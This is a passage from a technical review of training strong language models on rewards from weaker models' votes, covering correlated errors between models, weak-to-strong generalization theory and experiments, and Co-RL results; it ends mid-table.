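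Chen also proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a pool of three or more models fails together. They do not determine the accuracy of a vote either, as an example with two panels of three models answering two-option questions shows. In both panels, each model is wrong on half of the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so the pairwise correlation is zero.

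- In panel A, all three models are right on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, exactly two are wrong, with each pair taking an equal share. The majority is right 25% of the time.
- In panel B, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, exactly one is wrong, with each model taking an equal share. The majority is right 75% of the time.

Liu's formula avoids this ambiguity only by assuming a particular distribution of difficulty. A measured correlation of 0.47 therefore makes a poor vote likely but not certain, and the only sure way to check is to grade the panel's votes on labeled questions.

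### Whether errors become more alike as models improve

Two studies from 2025 found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if wrong choices were random. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

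Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Higher accuracy was separately associated with more similar errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

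Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes the models' confidence into account:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models pick the same option if each samples from its own probabilities, and c_exp is the value expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models both give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. Then c_exp is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If c_obs is 0.70, κ_p is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

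Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors on both benchmarks. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so little of the trend can be explained by strong models failing only on the hardest questions, where all models might make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues warn that the trend could weaken juries made up of language models.

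More recent work mostly agrees:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better. On one benchmark, frontier models were more accurate than open-weight models but shared more of their errors, with a correlation of 0.42 between models from different providers. On a second benchmark, about safety, the difference was smaller for some of the models.
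- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with two of them significantly more often than chance predicts, and both sides gave these answers with high confidence. The result for the strongest Claude model was not significant, as it rested on only 12 questions.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three providers' models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasts probably overstate the similarity, since an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

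Weak models share fewer errors with each other than strong models do, which helps when they serve as references for a strong policy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that frontier and open-weight judges shared fewer errors across the two groups than within each group, so a weak panel may be right on questions that a strong policy misses. But Kim and colleagues found that almost every pair of models, including pairs of weak ones, agreed on wrong answers more often than chance predicts.

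Another experiment used a weaker model's answers in place of the correct ones. A model more accurate than this judge scored below its true accuracy because the judge, like an agreement reward, penalized correct minority answers.

### How many references a trainer needs

Correlation sharply reduces what each additional reference contributes. The share of correct votes among M references has the same variance as it would among M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.47, nine references are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones by this measure, and adding more references never raises this above about 2.1.

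More accurate or more varied references can lift the panel above the policy when adding more references cannot. In the open-answer example, a panel of four references with 65% accuracy reached 79.3%. Raising their accuracy to 70% at the same correlation brings the panel to 83.2%, and keeping them at 65% but lowering the correlation to 0.30 brings it to 84.1%. Either change is enough to overtake the policy.

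Larger panels do help if the models' wrong answers vary widely. Liu raised the number of models from two to six and averaged accuracy over all possible panels of each size. It rose from 41% to 73% on AIME 2024, but only from 96% to 99% on GSM8K. Most of the two-model panels' losses on AIME probably came from disagreements that a third vote could settle. After the first few reference models, a trainer would usually gain more from adding a model that fails on different questions than from adding another similar one.

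### One strong model among weak ones

Liu acknowledges that the consensus does not beat the best member of a panel whose members differ greatly in strength, as a strong policy and weak references do. Even if the policy also votes, the majority may be less accurate than the policy alone. For example, if a policy that is 80% accurate on two-option questions votes with two independent references that are each 65% accurate, the majority is right 78.7% of the time. With four such references, the majority reaches 81.1%, but only because their errors are independent.

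In measured votes too, the majority tended to be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chen formed all 455 panels of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, their majority was 10 points less accurate than the best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix.

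When models read each other's answers before voting, a weak model can correct a strong one, but it can also mislead it. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, tested panels of three models that revised their answers over four rounds. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model joined two copies of Gemma-3-12B, which was almost 11 points more accurate on the 300 questions used. When a Gemma copy was wrong and Qwen was right, Gemma corrected itself in the next round 62.5% of the time. But Qwen's wrong answers also misled Gemma, which nearly canceled the benefit and left the panel 1.2 points more accurate than one made up of three Gemma copies. In the five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could make the full comparison, the majority never exceeded the best accuracy of the most influential member.

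The results are better when the references are only slightly weaker than the best model. Chen selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared panels of three with three samples from the best model. The mixed panels were more accurate by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between their members' errors was 0.42, compared with 0.80 between samples from the best model. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

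The second premise can therefore be false, but mainly when the references are nearly as accurate as the policy and fail on different questions. The gains measured so far under those conditions are a few points. When the policy is 80% accurate and the references are 65% accurate, the premise is likely to hold, given the measured correlations, and adding references does little to change that.

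## Learning more than the weak labels contain: weak-to-strong generalization

Even if the second premise holds, the cap argument still depends on the third, that the policy learns only what the reward favors. Researchers have studied this assumption most closely in supervised fine-tuning, where a strong model trains directly on a weaker model's answers instead of earning a reward for matching them. The strong model often becomes more accurate than the answers it trained on, which is called weak-to-strong generalization.

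### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term and the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. Each experiment had three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on half of a dataset with true labels, then let it label the other half.
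2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. For comparison, fine-tune the same large model on true labels. Its accuracy serves as the ceiling.

The result is expressed as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The PGR is 0 if the student is no more accurate than its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would when trained on true labels. In one experiment on image classification, the supervisor was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6%. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model that had learned from unlabeled images. The student scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones, so its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 41.5%.

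The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | One of two labels | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models are close in size |
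| Reward modeling | Which of two chatbot responses people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students were more accurate than their supervisors in almost every setting. Burns and colleagues explain this as elicitation, meaning that the student could already do the task and needed the labels only to identify which task it was. Some of their other results support this. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the right answers easier to read from a student's internal activations. A linear classifier trained on those activations with true labels averaged 72% accuracy before fine-tuning on weak labels and 78% after, while full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%.

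Elicitation may have been unusually easy here, because the pretraining text probably contained questions like those in the benchmarks. The image experiment avoids this problem, since DINO never trained on labels.

### Better than the supervisor but worse than before

The PGR does not account for the student's accuracy before training, which matters when a policy starts out more accurate than its references. Suppose the consensus is 65% accurate, and the policy starts at 80% and would reach 90% if trained on true labels. If training on weak labels takes the policy to 75%, the PGR is 40%, even though the policy has lost 5 percentage points.

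This kind of loss occurred in the chess experiments, where some large students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning. On the language benchmarks, most models did poorly before fine-tuning, so it could not lower their accuracy much. A positive PGR therefore shows that a student can become more accurate than its labels, but not that a strong policy would benefit from training on them.

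### A loss that lets the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label. Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own confident predictions even if they contradict the label. For tasks with two labels, the student trains toward this target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

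The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the right label is 1, the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.3, and the student gives it 0.9. Without the confidence loss, the target is 0.3 and the update pulls the student strongly toward the wrong label. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student hardly moves. But if the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is right, the same formula preserves the student's error. The method therefore helps only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees.

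With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it.

### How correct labels can outweigh wrong ones

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes two ways a student can become more accurate than its labels. In pseudo-label correction, the student gets examples right that the supervisor labeled wrongly. In coverage expansion, it does well on examples that the supervisor left unlabeled.

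In their main example, the supervisor is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabeled. It therefore wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" as positive. A student can correct this error as follows.

1. Suppose the training data contain this review and three paraphrases that say "horrible" instead. The rule labels those three correctly.
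2. The student has learned from pretraining that the four reviews mean nearly the same thing, so it tends to give them the same label.
3. Calling all four positive contradicts three weak labels, while calling all four negative contradicts only one.
4. Training to match the weak labels therefore leads the student to call all four negative, which is right.

A further paraphrase, "a dreadful waste of time", has no label, but the student will call it negative too.

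The theory requires expansion, meaning that mislabeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases. It also requires robustness, meaning that the student usually gives neighbors the same answer. If three of the four reviews had the wrong label, the same process would spread the error to the fourth, and the student would be less accurate than its labels. A student that only counts words corrects no errors, because it can reproduce the rule exactly by relying on "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring every other word.

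For a fully robust student, Lang and colleagues prove this bound for each class of examples:

student's error rate ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + e × (1 − 1.5c)

Here e is the error rate of the weak labels and c measures expansion. Any sufficiently large set of correctly labeled examples must have neighbors among the mislabeled ones, and the share of mislabeled examples that are neighbors must be at least c times the set's share of the correctly labeled examples. If c is 0.5, a set with 40% of the correctly labeled examples has at least 20% of the mislabeled ones as neighbors.

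Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar vectors.

| Reviews containing either word | Error rate of the rule | c | Bound | Student's error rate, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

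For positive reviews, the student disagreed with 29% of the weak labels, so the bound is 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.497) = 0.37. This is higher than the rule's error rate, so the theory doesn't guarantee any correction, and none occurred. For negative reviews, the simple formula gives 9% and a tighter version gives the 5% in the table. On reviews with no weak label, the student's error rate was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive reviews, much better than guessing.

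*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and attributes the effect to "overlap" examples, which contain both a simple pattern that the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can learn. The weak model labels these examples correctly using the simple pattern. The strong model learns the harder pattern from those labels and can then apply it to examples the weak model gets wrong.

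### When disagreement equals improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. Their main result is

student's error ≤ weak model's error − misfit

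so the student improves on the weak model by at least as much as it fails to fit the weak labels.

Suppose the right answers for the inputs x = 1 and x = 2 are 1 and 2. The weak model answers 2 both times, and the student can only learn rules of the form y = ax. The least-squares fit to the weak labels has a = 1.2, so the student predicts 1.2 and 2.4.

- The weak model's error is (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.5.
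- The misfit is (0.8² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.4.
- The student's error is (0.2² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.1, which is the weak model's error minus the misfit.

Now suppose the weak model answers 1.5 and 3 instead. The student can fit these labels perfectly with a = 1.5, so the misfit is zero and the student is exactly as wrong as the weak model.

In the proof, the functions the student can learn form a geometric region, and the weak labels are a point outside it. Training finds the point in the region nearest to the weak labels. If the region is convex and contains the true function, the lines from that nearest point to the weak labels and to the true function form an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The region is convex if any weighted average of two learnable functions is also learnable, which is true when training adjusts only the model's last linear layer.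 If the student can only approximate the true function, or sees a limited number of examples, the inequality holds with an added error term.

In experiments that predicted properties of molecules such as solubility, the gain in accuracy was almost equal to the misfit. But when Charikar and colleagues swapped the strong and weak models in simulations, the misfit matched the loss in accuracy. Disagreement with the labels is therefore a good sign only if the student can represent the truth better than the model that produced the labels.

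Language models mostly choose between discrete answers, which this theorem does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification. Without assuming convexity, they analyze combinations of several strong models and get a result with an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. A lower cross-entropy does not guarantee more correct answers, however. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's classification error. It finds that the main limits come from the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and it recommends against long training on weak labels.

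### Errors that the student can predict

Both theories require the weak model's errors to be hard for the student to reproduce. In the film review example, the student could copy an error only by contradicting correct labels on similar reviews. In the numerical example, no rule the student could learn fitted both weak labels.

Burns and colleagues tested this requirement by giving students labels with different kinds of errors. The students were linear classifiers that used a language model's internal features to judge answers to science questions.

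- **Predictable errors:** the supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could copy it exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor.
- **Random errors:** the researchers flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
- **Both:** the researchers added random flips to a predictable supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had without the flips.

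In the last case, the student filtered out the random errors but learned the predictable ones. A more extreme test made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from about 80% to less than 5% with it.

These experiments did not test panels of references, but their results suggest that a panel's labels may help a strong student less than their higher accuracy implies. Voting mainly removes scattered errors, which the student might have ignored anyway. Shared misconceptions survive the vote, and a strong model can learn them because they follow rules.

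Only experiments can show how predictable a real weak model's errors are, and the results from Burns and colleagues are encouraging. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models may predict human errors very well, because they learn from human text.

### Training on a weaker model's reasoning

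A label doesn't show how to reach an answer. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) therefore trained student models on smaller models' complete solutions to MATH problems. The smaller models, the teachers, had already learned step-by-step reasoning through reinforcement learning with true labels, but the students had not. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

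| Student and teacher | Teacher | Student before | After training on all solutions | After training on correct solutions only | Student after reinforcement learning with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, 0.5B teacher | 32.2% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 59.0% | 60.2% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| 14B student, 1.5B teacher | 59.0% | 62.2% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |

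The 14-billion-parameter student is the clearest counterexample to premise 3. It gained 8 points from training on unfiltered solutions by a teacher that was less accurate than the student was before training. It also improved on three other mathematics benchmarks, and the teacher was less accurate than the student on all of them.

The smallest teacher's unfiltered solutions instead lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 8.2 points. Yuan and colleagues' measure, which is similar to the PGR, is still 41% for this student because it compares the student with a teacher that scored only 32.2%. Their headline result, that weak supervision recovers about 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning, comes from training on correct solutions only. Selecting those requires true labels, which a trainer who relies on agreement does not have.

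The gains probably came more from how the teachers reasoned than from their answers. Yuan and colleagues found that a teacher's reasoning ability mattered more than its size or final accuracy. A policy that has already learned to reason at length would presumably gain less from the teachers' solutions, but these experiments did not include one.

### Too much training on weak labels

In Charikar and colleagues' theory, the gain lasts however long the student trains, because the student cannot represent some of its supervisor's errors. A large language model has far fewer such limits when training adjusts all its weights. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, such a student would copy its supervisor perfectly and its PGR would fall to zero.

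They observed the beginning of this decline. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised the PGR by about 5 points for reward modeling and 15 points for the language benchmarks, but finding that point requires true labels. The confidence loss reduced the drop in accuracy on the language benchmarks.

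Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found the same problem in mathematical reasoning. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on Llama 3 8B Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems, the student scored 75.2%, with a PGR of only 7%. When they kept only answers that the weak model gave consistently, the student reached 80.3% and the PGR rose to 99%. A further round, in which the improved student answered the discarded questions, raised the score to 81.5% and the PGR to 121%. The changes in PGR look large because the gap between the weak model and the ceiling was only about 5.6 points, as calculated from these figures. A PGR above 100% means that the student did better than the same model fine-tuned on true labels, so the "ceiling" is not a strict upper limit.

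### Gains that disappear on other data

Most of these experiments tested students on the same kind of data they trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels from one dataset of human preferences and tested them on others. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another dataset about harmful responses.

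The confidence loss did not solve this problem. One student trained with it had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset but scored 0.39 points lower than its supervisor on another. A PGR that high arises only when the supervisor and the ceiling are almost equally accurate, because dividing by such a small gap inflates even a tiny gain.

Le and colleagues suspect that weak labels pull the student toward features specific to the training dataset, so they added a penalty for moving the student's internal representations away from the pretrained model's. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained with it still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on a new dataset.

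### What changes when the weak model supplies a reward

Burns and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and neither theory covers a policy that learns from its own samples. Applying these results to an agreement reward therefore involves some extrapolation.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the student on solutions written by the weak model, so it learned the weak model's reasoning, including its mistakes. An agreement reward instead trains the policy on its own solutions, so it cannot teach an answer or method that never appears in the policy's samples. It is not certain that this makes an agreement reward safer, because even the smallest teacher's solutions helped the student once Yuan and colleagues removed the incorrect ones.

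Both methods make correct minority answers less probable, but by different amounts. In the simplified setting with one right answer and one wrong one, let p be the policy's probability of being right. Fine-tuning on a wrong label applies a gradient of −p to the log-odds of the right answer. With a wrong consensus and a large group of samples, GRPO applies a gradient of −√(p(1 − p)).

| Policy's probability of the right answer | Push from a wrong label in fine-tuning | Push from a wrong consensus in GRPO |
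|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.10 |

Fine-tuning pushes hardest against the answers the policy is most confident in, while the agreement reward hardly affects them. This calculation again treats each question separately, but in Lang and colleagues' theory, similar examples influence one another. If the same happens in reinforcement learning, and the consensus is right on three similar problems but wrong on a fourth, reinforcing the right method on the first three could outweigh the penalty for using it on the fourth. This is plausible, but the supervised experiments do not test it.

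With fixed references, the simplified model of GRPO predicts that long training ends in complete imitation, as Burns and colleagues expect from fine-tuning. Repeating questions may be a particular risk, because with enough passes the policy could memorize even errors that follow no pattern.

Early stopping works with any training method, but the trainer has to know when to stop. Burns and colleagues stopped their language runs according to agreement with weak labels on held-out examples. Stopping by true labels would have given a PGR about 10 points higher. Agreement is also a flawed signal when it is the reward, since it can keep rising while accuracy falls. A small set of questions with known answers would be a better guide. Le and colleagues use a penalty that limits changes to internal representations. Its counterpart in reinforcement learning is the common penalty for moving away from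 the starting policy, which limits changes to output probabilities instead.

The confidence loss is harder to transfer. The obvious version would give an answer a reward of 1 − α for matching the consensus, plus α for matching the policy's own most frequent answer. In the earlier group, with six right answers and two that match a wrong consensus, setting α = 0.75 gives the right answers 0.75 and the wrong ones 0.25. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, the same as if only the policy's most frequent answer were rewarded. With α = 0.25, they are −0.58 and +1.73, the same as if only matching the consensus were rewarded. In a group with two different answers, changing α therefore has no effect on the advantages unless it reaches or crosses one half.

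Above one half, the policy would ignore the references whenever its own majority disagreed with them, which brings back the risks of self-voting. Burns and colleagues partly protected against this by setting the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as 1, which kept the student's own predictions from all favoring the same label. They note that this balancing is practical only when there are few possible labels. Math problems with open answers have no such balance to enforce, so a policy could still drift toward giving the same final answer to every question.

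## Reinforcement learning with weaker models as the source of reward

Supervised fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers can make a strong model more accurate than those answers, but an agreement reward works differently and has to be tested separately. The closest tests come from Yang and colleagues, whose method, Co-RL, has separate models reward one another. In several of their runs, the policy began more accurate than the model that voted on its answers, and it improved in each of those runs. These runs test two premises of the cap argument: that the policy learns only what the reward favors, and that the references do not improve.

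### A policy that became better than its reference's vote

In Co-RL, two models each answer a question 12 times, and each gets the agreement reward for matching the other's vote. Yang and colleagues trained language models this way, making two passes through the harder problems in MATH. They then tested the models on three mathematics benchmarks, three programming benchmarks, and the science benchmark GPQA.

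The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 50.4% on these benchmarks before training. Its two references were Qwen2.5-3B, which averaged 42.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 44.7% despite having slightly more parameters than the policy.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|
| Votes of Qwen2.5-3B | 55.8% |
| Votes of Qwen2.5-3B, while the two models train each other | 57.4% |
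| Votes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the two models train each other | 58.2% |
| True labels | 57.9% |

In the first row, the 3B model was apparently fixed, since Yang and colleagues contrast this run with joint training. The policy still gained 5.4 points. In the second row, the 3B model also improved, from 42.1% to 47.8%, but stayed below the policy's starting 50.4%. The policy's improvement therefore did not come from its reference overtaking it on average.

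These averages come from single answers, but the reward depends on a vote, which is usually more accurate. On MATH-500, which resembles the training problems most closely, the two Qwen models were only 2.8 points apart before training (55.8% and 58.6%). The 3B model's vote may therefore have been more accurate than the 7B model's single answers. If so, the second premise was false in the first run, and the 7B model would have improved even by imitating the vote completely.

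The pair with Llama gives clearer evidence against the cap, because a follow-up test measured the accuracy of votes. After joint training, a vote over eight of Llama's answers was right on 62.0% of MATH-500. Qwen scored 80.0% with a vote over its own answers. In a variant of Co-RL where one model saw rephrased questions, Qwen scored 76.4% with single answers. A policy that only imitated Llama's consensus would have scored about 62%. MATH-500 does not contain the training problems, so Llama's votes may have been somewhat more or less accurate during training, but a difference of 14 to 18 points is hard to explain that way.

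### Runs with larger gaps in ability

A run with three models had a larger gap in math, the subject of the training problems. Each model's reward came from the votes of one other model, in a ring. Before training, Phi-4-mini-Instruct scored 68.4% on MATH-500, compared with 55.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and 43.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so whichever model voted on Phi's answers was at least 12 points weaker. Phi still rose to 71.8%, although it reached 72.8% when it trained on its own votes and 74.4% with true labels.

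The largest gap was between two models that answer mathematical questions about images. InternVL3.5-8B averaged 71.43% on four benchmarks before training, and its reference, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 51.93%. Yang and colleagues trained the pair on two datasets separately.

| Training data | InternVL with its own votes | InternVL with Qwen's votes | InternVL with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| multimodal-open-r1 | 73.20% | 73.05% | 72.96% |
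| MMR1-Math | 73.72% | 74.20% | 73.97% |

Qwen also improved, but only to 54.42% and 53.56%, still at least 17 points below InternVL's starting level. InternVL nevertheless improved on all four benchmarks in both runs. But it did about as well with its own votes, so there is little sign that it learned anything from Qwen.

Short training may partly explain this. The image models made only one pass through their data, while the simplified model of GRPO describes where a policy ends up after long training. The language models had not reached complete imitation either. At the end of training, the votes of two models agreed on an average of 68.4% of problems when the models came from different families, and 79.8% when they came from the same family.

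### What changes when the reference also trains

Joint training scored 1.6 points higher than training with the 3B reference, which was apparently fixed. A theorem by Yang and colleagues may explain the difference. In its simplified setting, with one right answer and one wrong one, a policy trained with a fixed reference eventually learns whichever answer the reference usually gives. If two models train on each other's votes instead, the outcome depends on both.

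Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that models A and B answer a particular question correctly before training.

- If p_A + p_B is above 1, both models converge to the right answer.
- If p_A + p_B is below 1, both converge to the wrong answer.
- If p_A + p_B is exactly 1, both approach a probability of one half.

The proof works as follows.

1. Each model moves toward the right answer if the other is right more than half the time, and away from it otherwise. If both start above one half, they reinforce each other until both reach 1. If both start below, they fall to 0.
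2. If one starts above one half and the other below, they move toward each other. The outcome depends on which of them crosses one half first.
3. Let V(p) be the probability that a vote is right when each answer is right with probability p. In the equation for a fixed reference, dp/dt is the product of 2V − 1 and several positive factors. Call the product of those positive factors q(p), and define F(p) as the integral of (2V(u) − 1)/q(u) from u = ½ to u = p. F is zero at one half and grows equally in both directions, so it measures how far a model is from being undecided.
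4. F(p_A) and F(p_B) both change at the rate (2V(p_A) − 1)(2V(p_B) − 1), so the difference between them stays constant. The model that starts closer to one half therefore gets there first and joins the other model's side.

Suppose A is right with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.7. These sum to 1.1, which is more than 1, so both models learn the right answer. A starts 0.1 below 0.5 and B starts 0.2 above it, so A rises to 0.5 before B falls to it. If each vote uses three answers, B has fallen only to about 0.68 by the time A reaches 0.5. If A had been trained on its own votes instead, its probability of being right would have fallen to 0.

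If A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3, the sum is 0.9, so both models learn the wrong answer, although A would have learned the right one by self-voting. Yang and colleagues use their theorem to explain how one model can help another learn the right answer. The harmful case described here is inferred from the theorem and isn't one of their examples, but it matters more for a strong policy with a weak reference.

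| Policy's chance of being right | Reference's chance of being right | Policy after self-voting | Policy with a fixed reference | Policy after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Right | Wrong | Right |

The last two rows show why the fourth premise matters. A fixed reference that is usually wrong keeps misleading the policy, but one that also trains can learn the right answer from the policy. A policy that is right 90% of the time needs a reference that is right more than 50% of the time if the reference is fixed, but only more than 10% of the time if it also trains.

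The theorem does not guarantee that joint training helps overall. Compared with separate self-voting, joint training doubles the share of starting points from which both models succeed, from a quarter to half, but it also doubles the share from which both fail. If all combinations of p_A and p_B were equally common, the models would average 50% with either method. Joint training improves on self-voting only if, where the two models disagree, the one further from one half is usually right.

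Like the model with a fixed reference, the theorem allows only one wrong answer, follows the average of very small updates without clipping or a penalty, and treats each question in isolation. It also assumes that both models have the same learning rate and take the same odd number of samples (at least three), and that neither starts out always right or always wrong on the question.

Assuming only one possible wrong answer is probably too pessimistic for open questions. If the reference in the second row spreads its errors over many different answers, the right answer can still win its vote, and the policy would then keep that answer.

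Yang and colleagues also found that less similar models helped each other more. They compared three versions of Co-RL on four language models: partners from the same family, partners from different families, and partners from different families with one model seeing rephrased questions. Across these 12 runs, partners that agreed less made larger gains over self-voting (a correlation of 0.88). This fits the theorem, since two models that always agree cannot correct each other. But the differences in agreement came from only three set-ups, so other effects of changing the partner or the questions could also have contributed to the gains.

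### Gains that need no reference

Qwen2.5-7B also improved without any other model. It reached 54.9% with self-voting and 56.7% with RENT, a method that rewards a model for making confident predictions about each next token. These were gains of 4.5 and 6.3 points, compared with 7.8 points with Llama as its partner. RENT also did better than the votes of the apparently fixed 3B model, with which Qwen2.5-7B reached 55.8%.

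Joint training uses twice as much computation as training one model, so the follow-up test with votes gives a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues trained both members of each pair separately on their own votes, then allowed every model eight answers per test question. On the three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 71.0% after self-voting and 73.0% after joint training. Its weaker partner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gained slightly more, averaging 60.5% after self-voting and 63.6% after joint training. In a pair of 3B models, the stronger one gained only 0.3 points from joint training.

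Self-voting eventually caused Qwen2.5-7B to collapse too, which these scores don't show. By the end of training, Co-RL was about 22 points ahead on MATH-500. The main results list 74.4% on that benchmark for self-voting and 76.4% for Co-RL with rephrased questions, so the self-voting score must come from before the collapse. A weaker reference may therefore be useful because it prevents this collapse, even if the policy can learn little from it.

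With rephrased questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.3% under Co-RL, slightly above the 57.9% for true labels. But true labels did better on all three mathematics benchmarks and two of the three programming benchmarks. Co-RL's higher average comes from GPQA, where it scored 31.3% and the policy trained with true labels scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing among four options. The difference is about 14 of 198 questions, on a subject that neither model trained on.

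### Fine-tuning on solutions that a panel confirms

Liu compared the same three sources of reward (other models, the policy itself and true labels) with a simpler training method, called rejection sampling.

1. The policy wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 problems from GSM8K.
2. A program kept up to two solutions per problem whose final answer matched a target. The target was the consensus of three other models, the policy's own most frequent answer, or the true label.
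3. The policy trained on the kept solutions for three passes.

This method discourages correct minority answers less than GRPO does, because it leaves them out of the training data instead of giving them a negative advantage. If the consensus is wrong, however, the policy still trains on any of its own solutions that reached the same wrong answer.

The policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. On MATH-500, they scored about 55% and 50.5% before training. The table shows how many percentage points each gained or lost.

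| Policy | Target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
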